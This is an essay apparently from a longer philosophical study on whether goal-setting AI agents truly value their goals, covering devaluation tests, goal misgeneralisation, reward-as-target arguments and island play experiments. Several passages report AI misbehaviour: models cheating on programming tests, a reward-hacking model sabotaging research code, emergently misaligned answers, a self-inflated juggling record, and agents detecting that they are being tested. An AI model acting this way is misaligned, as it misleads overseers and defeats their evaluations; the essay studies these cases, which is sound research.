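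The theory distinguishes several ways of following an external rule. For example, four medics might wash their hands between patients because their hospital told them to. The first does it because an inspector is watching, and the second because she would feel ashamed if she didn't. The third believes it protects her patients, and the fourth has come to see it as part of being the kind of medic she wants to be. According to the theory, their motivation becomes more autonomous from the first medic to the fourth, even though the rule came from the same source. A self-set goal can still fall short of autonomy. Someone might choose to go on a strict diet because she feels worthless when she gains weight, but the pressure behind that goal resembles the second medic's shame.

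On this theory, an agent that sets its own goal has autonomous motivation only if it also endorses the goal. Endorsement is what separates thick from thin valuing.

In people, however, where a goal comes from does seem to affect its standing. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on their past year. Half of them then wrote three personal goals. The other half copied out, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflections. The researchers asked everyone how far they felt they had authored the goals and, separately, how far the goals felt like their own.

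The AI's goals scored higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. But the people who received them reported less ownership (an average of 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 for people who wrote their own) and less commitment (4.5 compared with 6.1). Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a second survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 73% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 47% of those with AI-written goals.

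A goal's origin and its standing are still different things. Ownership ratings for the AI-written goals averaged close to the middle of the scale and varied more than twice as much as the ratings in the other group. This suggests that a fair number of people felt a goal was theirs even though they had not written it. Chi and colleagues note that self-determination theory does not require goals to originate from the self, and conclude only that most participants had not made the AI's goals their own within two weeks.

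The study also can't show how much of the difference comes from authorship itself. GPT-5.2 chose the subjects of the goals as well as the wording, so some people may have felt less committed because the goals didn't match what they wanted. Participants also knew that an AI had written their goals, which may have lowered their ratings. The later reports of action partly address this concern, but they too are self-reports.

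According to Chi and colleagues, the effect occurs because people who write a goal put thought into it, learn why they prefer it to the alternatives, and control how it turns out. CURIOUS sets a goal by comparing success rates and making a weighted random choice, which doesn't resemble the thinking that makes people feel a goal is theirs. If their explanation is right, the study gives no reason to expect that a machine will care more about targets it selects for itself than about targets an engineer supplies.

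### Which writers make the slide

Researchers vary in how carefully they treat the difference. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) plainly does not claim that agents determine their own ends, although its proposal to equate autonomy with being autotelic sounds like a move from one sense to the other. The paper first describes a "truly autonomous" agent, which decides what to do with no regard for human needs, and says it would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". It therefore settles for "a weaker notion of autonomy", in which an agent sets its own goals and learns to reach them using its own learning signals. The aim is for ordinary people to be able to teach these agents, partly by influencing which goals they choose.

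Sigaud and colleagues are less careful in their checklist of abilities, which compares artificial agents with children. The first item is autotelic learning. They write that children "automatically take ownership" of the goals they discover, and then give several programs full marks for autotelic learning. These programs do select goals and learn to reach them, but the checklist has no separate entry for taking ownership, so a reader could easily conclude that the programs do that too.

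Two 2025 papers on language models avoid the problem. *HERAKLES* presents self-set goals as a means of self-improvement, which is a claim about practice. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* acknowledges that developers constrain these goals.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) comes closer to moving from one sense to the other when it says an agent has its own goals because the agent plans its own subgoals. Planning subgoals may be enough for counting AIs, but it doesn't show that the goals matter to the agent, just as the obedient soldier's planning doesn't show that he cares about the bridge.

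### In defence of the vocabulary

Researchers who use these words have three reasonable replies, the first of which is that they have defined their terms. Scientists often give everyday words technical meanings, as physicists do with "work". Colas and colleagues list their definitions near the start of the survey, and a reader who uses those definitions will not be misled about what the systems do.

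Another reply is that these agents are partly models of child development, and a model doesn't need every property of the thing it represents. On this view, calling part of a program a "goal" only indicates which part of a child's mind it represents.

The third is that psychological words lead researchers to useful ideas. Colas and colleagues explain that most autotelic agents can only set themselves goals similar to those they have already encountered, which drastically limits what they discover, whereas children invent goals unlike anything they have seen. This comparison helped inspire IMAGINE, a system that recombines the words in goals it has already encountered. For instance, an agent that knows about growing blue objects and picking up red ones could set itself the goal of growing a red object. Agents that did this explored more and coped better with new goals. Comparing agents' goals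 with people's also reveals kinds of goal that agents rarely have, such as jumping twice, which one can't check by looking at a single moment.

### McDermott's warning

The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about this kind of vocabulary in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that programmers named parts of their programs after the mental abilities they hoped to produce, using names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He argued that a programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to be proving, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott recommended calling the loop something like G0034 and then seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

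We can try this on an autotelic agent by calling the target's code V, the goal-achievement function S and the goal sampler D. D draws a V, the policy acts, and S scores the result. Training adjusts the policy to get higher scores, and D draws another V. None of the experimental results depends on the old names. CURIOUS still recovers faster from a faulty sensor when D follows learning progress. But the argument that the agent determines its own ends is no longer tempting, because its second premise is now that an agent is committed to its Vs, which nobody would accept without evidence.

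The warning weakens the first two replies. If Colas and colleagues were only stipulating a technical meaning, they wouldn't need Elliot and Fryer's definition. They cite it because they want the technical notion to capture something of the psychological one, so it is fair to ask which parts it captures. People also tend to repeat a phrase without its definition, and someone who reads in a newspaper that a machine "sets its own goals" won't have the survey's list to hand.

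The reply about models is correct but incomplete, because a modeller still has to say which features of a child's goal the model leaves out. Steels notes that children who are truly engaged in play strongly resist having to interrupt it. This resistance is good evidence that they are committed to what they are doing, and the model has nothing that corresponds to it. When an episode ends while the robot arm is halfway through a push, the arm receives its next target and starts on that.

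McDermott's warning has much less force against the third reply. With IMAGINE, researchers compared their agents with children to find something the agents lacked, then tested whether adding it helped, which is close to what McDermott wanted. The same approach could work for commitment, but researchers would first have to say what a committed agent would do differently from one that only aims at whatever target it is given.

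## Tests that tell a practice target from a valued end

Psychologists have faced a similar question about rats. A hungry rat presses a lever and gets food. It may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to bring it, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press, much as people reach for the light switch in a room where they know the bulb has burned out. As long as the food keeps coming and the rat stays hungry, nobody can tell which by watching.

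### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) separated the two explanations with a test called outcome devaluation, in which researchers make an outcome worthless to an animal and see whether the animal still works for it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had earned, and others ill after they ate the second kind. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food.

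If the lever had still delivered food in this last stage, even a rat pressing from habit could have learned to stop, because each press would have brought it something nasty. Since the lever delivered nothing, a rat could respond to the change only by combining two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The free food controls for the possibility that illness might put rats off pressing in general. Every rat had been ill, and every rat would eventually stop pressing a lever that did nothing, so the relevant result is the difference between the groups. The rats that had fallen ill after the earned food pressed less than those that had fallen ill after the free food.

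Adams later trained rats for much longer, and their pressing did not drop after the same treatment. Many psychologists concluded that long training turns an action aimed at an outcome into a habit.

### Belief and desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend two criteria they proposed in 1990 for explaining an animal's action by its aims. Experiments must show that the action rests on a belief that it brings about an outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. Researchers test the desire by devaluing the outcome, and test the belief by changing what the action causes and seeing whether the animal adjusts.

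Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small light came on, and that pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The bird kept pecking and got nothing, so the light no longer signalled food and the pecking died away. Food then followed the light again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The critics Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in such an experiment might get food often enough to keep believing that its approach works. Heyes and Dickinson answer that the bird resumed pecking because *not* pecking had succeeded, which is the reverse of what a rational animal with that belief would do.

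They also warn that a failed test may be the experimenter's fault. Someone might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, expect this to change how much they want sugar water, see no change in their behaviour, and conclude that the rats weren't working for it. Dickinson and a colleague had found that rats do adjust to thirst, but only if they have already had the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty, because they first have to learn what these are worth to them in that state.

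### Stored values and plans

Machines differ in the same way. Butlin explains a common method called Q-learning, in which a system stores a value for each action in each situation. The value, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the system moves the stored value part of the way towards correcting this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

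R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The formula passes credit backwards, so an action that brings no immediate reward can gain value by leading to one that does.

A robot arm stacks a red block on a blue one in two moves, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Picking up the red block earns nothing, and placing it on the blue one earns 1 point. After long training, the stored value of placing is 1 and that of picking up is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while staying still is worth 0.

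The engineers then devalue the stack. With the arm switched off, they show the system pictures of finished stacks and pair each picture with a penalty of 1 point. The arm has taken no action, so neither stored value changes. When the engineers switch the arm back on, it compares 0.9 with 0 and picks up the block. Suppose that, as in the rats' test, it now receives no points or penalties. After its first attempt, the error for picking up is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so it will start its second attempt just as readily. But the value of placing has begun to fall, and over further attempts this will lower the value of picking up too. The arm therefore stops stacking gradually, and no sooner than it would have if the system had never been shown the pictures.

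A planning agent also has a model of the world, which predicts the result of each action. The agent predicts that picking up the block leads to a stack, then looks up the stack's current value. If the pictures have changed that value to −1, picking up the block is worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so the planner leaves the block alone on its first attempt.

Butlin would still call the first robot an agent, since its training reinforced picking up the block because this led to later reward. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that systems without a model of the world can even have intentions, of the fast, automatic kind psychologists call System 1. Neither claim conflicts with the devaluation test, which identifies what controls a behaviour now. Butlin's criterion concerns how the behaviour came about. The first robot stacks because stacking was rewarded in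 the past, so it doesn't meet the four-condition definition of a valued end, which requires acting *because the action promotes the outcome*.

### What to spoil

Passing the devaluation test shows that an agent is working for an outcome. But the first-aid trainee is also working for an outcome while she tries to revive her mannequin, so distinguishing her from the medic requires more than this test.

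Suppose the instructor tells the trainee that the mannequin is going to the dump this afternoon. She carries on, because she can learn as much from it as before. If he tells her that the hospital has just abandoned the technique she is practising, she has no reason to continue. The medic, by contrast, will keep treating a man on the pavement even if she has nothing more to learn from him, but she will stop the chest compressions if he sits up and speaks.

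An experimenter can therefore spoil the outcome for one group of agents and the lesson for another, much as Adams and Dickinson spoiled the earned food for some rats and the free food for others. If agents stop only when the outcome is spoiled, they were pursuing a valued end, and if they stop only when the lesson is spoiled, they were practising. If they stop in neither case, they may be acting from habit or may not have understood the change. A surgical resident who wants both to learn the skill and to keep the patient alive might slow down a little in both cases but stop in neither, so an experimenter could easily mistake her for someone acting from habit.

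### Five tests on one robot

Heyes and Dickinson observe that evolution makes even unintelligent behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so experimenters have to create situations in which the normal connections no longer hold. Training also makes unintelligent behaviour look sensible in robots, so each test below breaks a connection that usually holds between a target and its surroundings.

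Suppose the robot arm receives its target as an input and can also plan, remember earlier episodes and act between assignments. It is halfway through a long training run and has often stacked the red block on the blue one.

| What the engineers do | If the stack is a practice goal | If the stack is a valued end |
|---|---|---|
| Devalue finished stacks, but leave as much to learn as before | Keeps stacking | Stops stacking |
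| Replace the target halfway through with "green on yellow" | Switches and does not go back | Resists, or goes back to the red block when free |
| Wait until it stacks perfectly, then knock a stack over | Leaves the blocks where they fall | Rebuilds the stack |
| Offer a machine that will do all its stacking for it | Declines, or has no preference | Accepts |
| Hold a photograph of a finished stack in front of its camera | Accepts the score, or waits for a working camera | Gets round the photograph and builds the stack |

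The devaluation test can mislead in the same way the thirsty rats did. If the penalty never reaches the part of the system that evaluates stacks, even a planner will keep stacking. Long training can also produce a fixed routine that the robot runs without reconsidering midway, even though it would choose differently if it stopped to plan.

Replacing the target tells us little about an ordinary goal-conditioned policy, which can't refuse a new code. An agent that can refuse may still comply because it values obedience more than the stack, like the soldier who leaves his bridge when the order changes. Reluctance is also ambiguous, since a child who won't leave her blocks for dinner may care about playing and not about the tower. The robot's later behavior is more informative, because if it goes back to the red block when it has a free hour, neither the new code nor the new order explains why.

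Mastery is a poor test on its own. A robot that samples its goals uniformly keeps returning to skills it has perfected, and one that follows learning progress returns to a skill that has deteriorated, which can look like renewed concern for the outcome. The engineers can tell practice from concern for the outcome by disturbing the stack and the skill separately. They can knock over a stack while the arm works perfectly, or shift one of the arm's sensors while a finished stack is standing. A robot that values the stack has to respond when the stack falls, while a robot that practises has a reason to respond only to the shifted sensor.

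A robot offered a stacking machine faces a choice about its future success, as Nguyen does with the racquetball lessons he would refuse. The machine would produce more stacks but leave the robot nothing to practise. The robot might decline for an unrelated reason, such as a lack of table space, so the engineers could vary the offer from ten stacks a day to a thousand and see whether the number ever affects the choice. If the robot values stacks even slightly, the number should matter. Many systems can't take this test. CURIOUS, which picks its targets by a formula, can't represent such an offer, so its failure to accept one would not be evidence about what it values.

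The photograph test distinguishes an agent that wants a stack from one that wants a score, but the trainee also has reason to reject a false signal, because she can't learn from a heart monitor stuck on a healthy rhythm. She will ask the instructor to fix it, whereas a medic with the same fault will carry on with the compressions. The engineers can also break the camera so that a real stack scores nothing. A robot that values the stack has lost nothing it cares about, but one that is practising has lost the feedback it needs. A robot that accepts the photograph may simply have been fooled, as a medic might be by a convincing recording, so the engineers need to know that it can tell a photograph from a real stack.

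An agent that recognises any of these five tests may behave as it thinks the testers want, or as it thinks such a story should go. Before Cloos and colleagues sealed off the agents in their island experiment, some agents worked out from the surrounding files that they were experimental subjects and began writing notes about what the experiment was testing.

### Thirty hours on an island

The thirteen published runs with Claude came after that change. The agents read the position of every object as text, without pictures, and could walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. The island held twelve cubes, a ring and a rock that produced extra cubes if it hit something with enough force. Whenever an agent ended its turn, a program prompted it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

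The agents set themselves some elaborate challenges. One put eight cubes around a monument it called "Cathedral" and hopped round the whole ring without touching the ground. Another set out to place a cube on each of the island's eleven raised platforms in a single session, and called this the "Grand Slam". A third drew a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, first checking its notes for shapes it had already made. Cloos and colleagues used a language model to judge the thirteen runs, and it identified 495 episodes of play.

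One of the four tasks that followed was to build as many five-block towers as possible in an hour. Twelve cubes are enough for two, so an agent could build a third only if it knew how to get more cubes out of the rock. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the thirteen newcomers.

Cloos and colleagues then showed that one agent's skill was in its notes. When they deleted every mention of the rock trick from the notes, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the claim. The researchers selected these agents and repeated each test five times, so the results show that notes can hold a skill but not how often they do.

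The file that described the agents as curious and easily bored seems neither necessary nor sufficient for varied play, and the underlying model appears to matter more. Five more agents ran without that file and with much shorter instructions, and the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of things they did. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file and did far fewer kinds of things. However, the five agents still had memory files with instructions to record techniques and mistakes, and the rest of the set-up was unchanged.

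Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents enjoy anything, but they argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying memorised examples, because the agents acted in a new world and learned facts about it that improved their later performance. Six of the agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the designers hadn't known. This is a good argument that the agents learned, but an agent can learn from an activity whether or not it values the result.

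Nobody ran the five tests on these agents, though parts of the experiment come close. When the researchers assigned tasks, the experienced agents took them up and mostly did well, so their own projects did not keep them from new ones. The agent that drew figures moved on once it had made a shape, much as a novelty-based goal sampler would. Both facts fit practice goals, or an interest in the activity, better than ends the agents valued for their results. The agents could not prevent the hourly reset, so we can infer very little from their putting up with it.

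### The cancelled juggling record

One episode resembles the test with the photograph, except that the agent made the false signal itself. An agent in its twenty-second hour was trying to juggle two blocks. It had written a program that threw each block straight up, caught it and immediately threw it again. The program reported ten clean cycles, and the agent recorded the method as "bulletproof" and built a monument to the achievement.

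It then tried for fifty cycles, and the program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, since a thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It worked out that the block stayed close enough to grab for about 80 milliseconds after a throw, and the program had been grabbing it back at once. Only the first cycle had been real, and the earlier ten were probably no better.

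The agent added a 1.4-second pause between cycles and missed a catch in the second cycle. It lengthened the pause to 2.4 seconds and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. Then it withdrew the original claim in a new log entry and corrected its juggling instructions.

Cloos and colleagues present this as a stark example of activity pursued for its own sake. The evidence includes what the agent did, not just what it said. It had a recorded success that nobody was going to check, but it gave that up and went back to work. Its behaviour depended on whether the blocks had really flown, not only on the counter reaching fifty, as it would for an agent that cared about the feat.

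An agent with no interest in juggling might have done the same. The researchers' memory file required every agent to rewrite a belief as soon as it was disproven and to separate what it had verified from what it suspected, so the agent was following instructions when it corrected the record. The agent also ran on a coding assistant, which routinely repairs programs and reruns them, and a competent programmer will suspect a test that finishes impossibly fast. The agent stopped at ten real cycles and did not go back for fifty. Ten were enough to restore the claim in its notes, which suggests that it wanted a working method and an accurate record more than a long run of cycles.

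A third possibility is that the agent was imitating the sort of person who would be ashamed of a false record. Human writing contains many honest athletes, and a language model could continue the story in character. But an agent can value what it imitates. If a model imitated a scrupulous person in every situation, including when it had to choose how engineers should train it next, its scruples would meet the four conditions for a valued end and would be its own in the thin sense, however it had acquired them. Scruples that appeared only when the story called for them would not meet those conditions.

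A single episode can't distinguish these cases, and Cloos and colleagues chose this one because it was striking. A follow-up could remove the advice about disproven beliefs, make the agent give up another activity that hour to make the correction, or offer a device that juggles perfectly by itself. The episode is fairly good evidence that the agent cared, at least in that hour, about the difference between a real catch and a fake one, but weak evidence that it cared about juggling.

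### Do language models have stable preferences?

A valued end has to stay important to an agent from one situation to another, so researchers have investigated whether language models' preferences are stable in this way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between two described outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a number that would account for the choices. They found that larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. Random choices would not fit any such scale well, so this is evidence of some underlying order.

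The most damaging criticism is that small changes to the questions can change the answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined attempts to measure the cultural values of language models. It found that the results varied with the format of the questions, that a model's answers on some cultural dimensions did not predict its answers on others, and that instructing a model to adopt a particular outlook had erratic effects. Someone who chose tea over coffee only when the menu listed tea first would have little preference for tea. Forced choices make this problem worse because a model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has to pick one, and a quirk of the wording may decide which.

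Watching what models do avoids part of this problem. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose while moving around a virtual environment, sometimes with costs or rewards attached. Statements and choices often agreed, but how closely depended on the model and the conditions. The models' answers to a well-being questionnaire were inconsistent when the researchers changed the prompts in ways that should have made no difference. Agreement between words and choices is better evidence than words alone, but a model playing a consistent character would also produce it.

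The island runs add different evidence, since all thirteen agents used the same model and started from the same position. Some kinds of activity recurred across runs, which suggests that the model has general leanings. But the agents soon diverged, and these differences can't have come from the model's weights, which were identical and never changed. An agent's own notes could keep it on the same course for hours.

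The agent that drew on the ground for most of its thirty hours had written in its notes that jumping was useless and climbing a dead end, so it never set foot on the platforms that the other twelve agents explored. An observer could easily misread its behaviour as a lasting taste for drawing. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, the behaviour may reflect a false belief about what the agent could do as much as a desire to draw. Deleting those lines from its notes and giving it another thirty hours would help to distinguish these explanations.

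## How training on a goal can leave an agent valuing it

People sometimes come to value something they first wanted only as a means. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), gives the example of money. Money is worth only what it will buy, so in itself it is no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles. Yet some people would rather have money than spend it, and Mill noticed that this desire to have it can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade.

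Mill explained the change by association. Money helps a person get so many of the things he wants that he comes to want money for its own sake. Mill thought the same process that produces misers can also lead people to love virtue, after they first behave well for the sake of pleasure or to avoid pain.

Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, and he reconciled this with the miser by saying that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore called Mill's admissions a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the argument that pleasure is the only thing people desire. Moore's objection damages Mill's theory of happiness but not his observation about misers.

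### Motives that outlive their reasons

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that most adult motives develop this way. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that a motive can keep going after it has lost all connection with its origin. Many psychologists of his time instead traced every adult interest to a few instincts, which they thought continued to supply its energy. On Allport's view, a man who goes to sea to earn a living can still long for the sea after he has become a rich banker, and a student who picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour can stay absorbed in the subject for life.

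Allport's evidence is uneven. He cites rats that learned a task while hungry and often kept performing it when full, and factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew the bonus that had prompted it. The rats look like animals that have failed an outcome devaluation test, which suggests habit rather than a new desire. His example of a reluctant mother is better evidence. At first she looks after her child only because she fears the law and the neighbours. Years later the son is a disgrace who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. A habit of child care would not explain why she keeps finding new ways to help a grown man.

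Another psychologist, William McDougall, had raised a good objection to this kind of theory. If practising a skill can turn it into a motive, the skills people have practised most should be their strongest motives, yet hardly anyone gets dressed for its own sake. Allport answered that skills motivate people while they are still learning them. A new driver is eager to master the car, but once she has, she drives only to get somewhere. Interests such as science or a craft keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes mastering them.

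If Allport is right, people are likely to drop a practice goal that they can master and may keep one that they can never finish. The first-aid trainee will probably lose interest in the mannequin, but she might spend her life trying to become a better medic. It would be rash to apply this directly to machines, because Allport's explanation relies on the tension people feel over unfinished work. CURIOUS, the robot system that chooses goals by learning progress, does practise goals less once it has mastered them, but only because its programmers wrote a formula with that effect.

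### When a score takes over

C. Thi Nguyen, who describes striving players as dropping their ends after a game, has also studied cases where people keep ends they have taken on. In *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024), he describes what happens when someone with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version comes to dominate her decisions. Two friends of a relative of his spent a European holiday turning down operas because they wouldn't get enough steps on their fitness trackers. Prospective law students in the United States used to weigh what they wanted from a legal education. After a magazine began ranking law schools, most instead tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

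Using a number as a target isn't value capture if the person stays in control of it. Nguyen might aim at a daily step count for a few months and then ask whether he feels any better. If he doesn't, he can drop the target, because he has a fuller idea of health to judge it by. Core values are harder to give up than a step count or the ends of a game, and Nguyen notes in *Games* that changing them takes significant time and effort.

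Some people don't notice that their values have been captured. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by its citation count. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the citation count has replaced her way of applying the value without changing how she describes it. She would still say she values truth, so asking her would not reveal the change.

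Unlike a robot arm in training, all these people had values before the money, the course or the step count came along, and some of them could use those values to review what they were doing. The arm starts with an untrained policy and has only what training gives it, even if its engineers have a fuller idea of what they want.

### What a reward strengthens

When one of the arm's movements earns a high score, training strengthens whatever computation in the network helped produce that movement, regardless of what the computation was responding to. This makes similar movements more likely.

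This allows the learned goal to differ from the trained one. Suppose engineers are training the arm to move a red block to a spot near the edge of the table. If a lamp always happens to light the target spot, a computation that moves blocks towards the spot and one that moves blocks towards the light will produce the same movements and earn the same scores, so training will strengthen either one. The engineers will find out which one they have only when somebody moves the lamp.

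The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued on these grounds that reward is not the optimisation target, a claim that *Two Notions of a Goal* discusses. On this view, a reward changes the agent, and it is a mistake to assume that the agent will come to want rewards. A policy like the arm's receives images and codes as input, but not the reward, and training strengthens whatever the policy does with those inputs. If nothing in the network ever represented the reward, training had no reward-seeking computation to strengthen.

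The argument also explains why an agent that later found out about its reward might not tamper with it. If the agent had come to value blocks in the right places, it would have no reason to seize control of its scoring, because that would not move any blocks. Similarly, people often avoid a drug that they know would give them intense pleasure, because they care about other things and expect that the drug would make them care less about them.

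*Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims at from the measure of success that shapes the agent. It points out that people are born with very few aims and learn the rest from feedback. After training ends, an agent no longer learns from feedback, but it still acts on whatever aims the feedback produced.

### The case for reward as a target

There are still serious reasons to think that a capable agent might come to aim at reward. One is that proxies are unreliable. Moving blocks towards the light stops working if the lamp moves, and a policy that has to succeed at thousands of different tasks will meet many situations in which one proxy or another fails. An agent that worked out how each task is scored, and then did whatever scores well, would do well in all of them, and its advantage over one that relies on proxies would grow as training became more varied.

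Another reason is that language models, unlike the robot arm, have already learned from text about rewards, graders and AI systems that chase high scores before this training begins. Even on its first task, a model may consider what the grader will accept. If that thought leads to a better score, training will strengthen it. This follows from Turner's own argument that rewards strengthen whatever computations came before them.

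Some systems plan by explicitly predicting the reward from possible actions and choosing the actions with the highest prediction. We can naturally describe such a system as aiming at reward, or at least at its own prediction of reward.

Engineers could look for such an aim with a version of the photograph test, which lets a robot collect its score without building a stack. Reports that language models cheat on programming tests don't settle whether those models have this aim. A model that writes code to satisfy a badly designed test may be seeking the reward, or it may be trying to pass the test because it takes that to be the task. A model that wrote "this should get a higher reward" in its reasoning might mean only that the answer would be better. I think Turner is right that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but his case is much stronger for the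 robot arm than for a language model.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on what agents learn to pursue are several years old and use small game-playing networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

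The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that had merely become confused would have fallen into a pit or got stuck. (The coin may have had some slight pull, since the agent missed it a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.)

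The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But running right had always led to the coin, so the reward had strengthened running right. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

A further test bears on Turner's claim. The training method used two networks, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the wall at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming at whatever the critic rated highly, it would have kept the character at the wall or brought it back. Instead, all 114 times the character reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going.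 So the actor was not pursuing even the critic's estimate of reward.

### Keys, shields and a bad guide

Another of these experiments closely resembles Mill's example of money. The agent moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which would open one chest, and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

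They suggest that such substitutes tend to be simpler than the real objective, or to occur more often. For example, the agent finds keys sooner and more often than it opens chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar with shields. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the world without monsters, and they mostly stopped collecting shields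 once the monsters were gone.

In a third case, the agent could see its own reward. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly. An agent aiming at reward would have responded to the penalties by trying a different order, though this is evidence from only one agent.

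### Does the lesson spread?

Researchers have since tested whether training a language model on a narrow task changes its conduct elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had security flaws that the user was not told about. The model then also behaved differently in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about a fifth of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and much of the time the model answered normally.

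The researchers then kept the flawed code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not turn hostile in other conversations. The code was the same both times, so the spread of hostility must have depended on what the code implied about its writer.

That experiment trained the model to imitate examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about shortcuts for passing programming tasks without doing the work, then trained it on tasks where those shortcuts worked, using reinforcement learning. As the model learned to take the shortcuts, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users, and in one test it tried to sabotage research code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it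 behave well in chats, but some of the bad behaviour remained in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable largely prevented the other bad behaviour, though it still took the shortcuts.

So narrow training can change a model's behavior well outside the tasks it was trained on. It is less clear whether either model acquired a valued end with a stable weight, because both behaved badly in some settings and well in others.

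### Are interchangeable goals safer?

An autotelic agent practises on many targets, which seems to give it some protection against coming to value any one of them. In one episode the arm's code sets the target as the red block near the edge, and in the next as the block in the middle. An arm with a lasting attachment to the edge would lose reward whenever the code set a different target, so training should remove the attachment. The arm learns to treat the target as an input, and has no reason to prefer one input to another.

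The protection depends on how evenly the sampler picks targets. A skilled arm that ignores its code and always goes for the most common target succeeds in a share p of its episodes, where p is the share that use that target. Learning to read the code can therefore raise its success rate by at most 1 − p, which is 99 percentage points with a hundred equally common targets but only two points if one target comes up 98% of the time.

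Two points may still be enough, since random coins in 2% of the CoinRun levels made a large difference. But Langosco and colleagues also had a less encouraging result. They trained an agent to find cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Although the cheese moved in every episode, it stayed close enough to the corner that heading there still worked. The random coins, by contrast, were sometimes in places where running right would miss them. Variation in the goals therefore helps if it makes the unwanted shortcut fail. Without the random coins, the 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in nearly every other respect, but running right still reached the coin.

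A more serious problem is that the varied targets still have things in common. Whichever target the arm's code specifies, it helps to keep hold of the block and finish the job, so every successful episode can strengthen those tendencies. The arm might then come to value finishing as an end, even though it would not value any single target that way.

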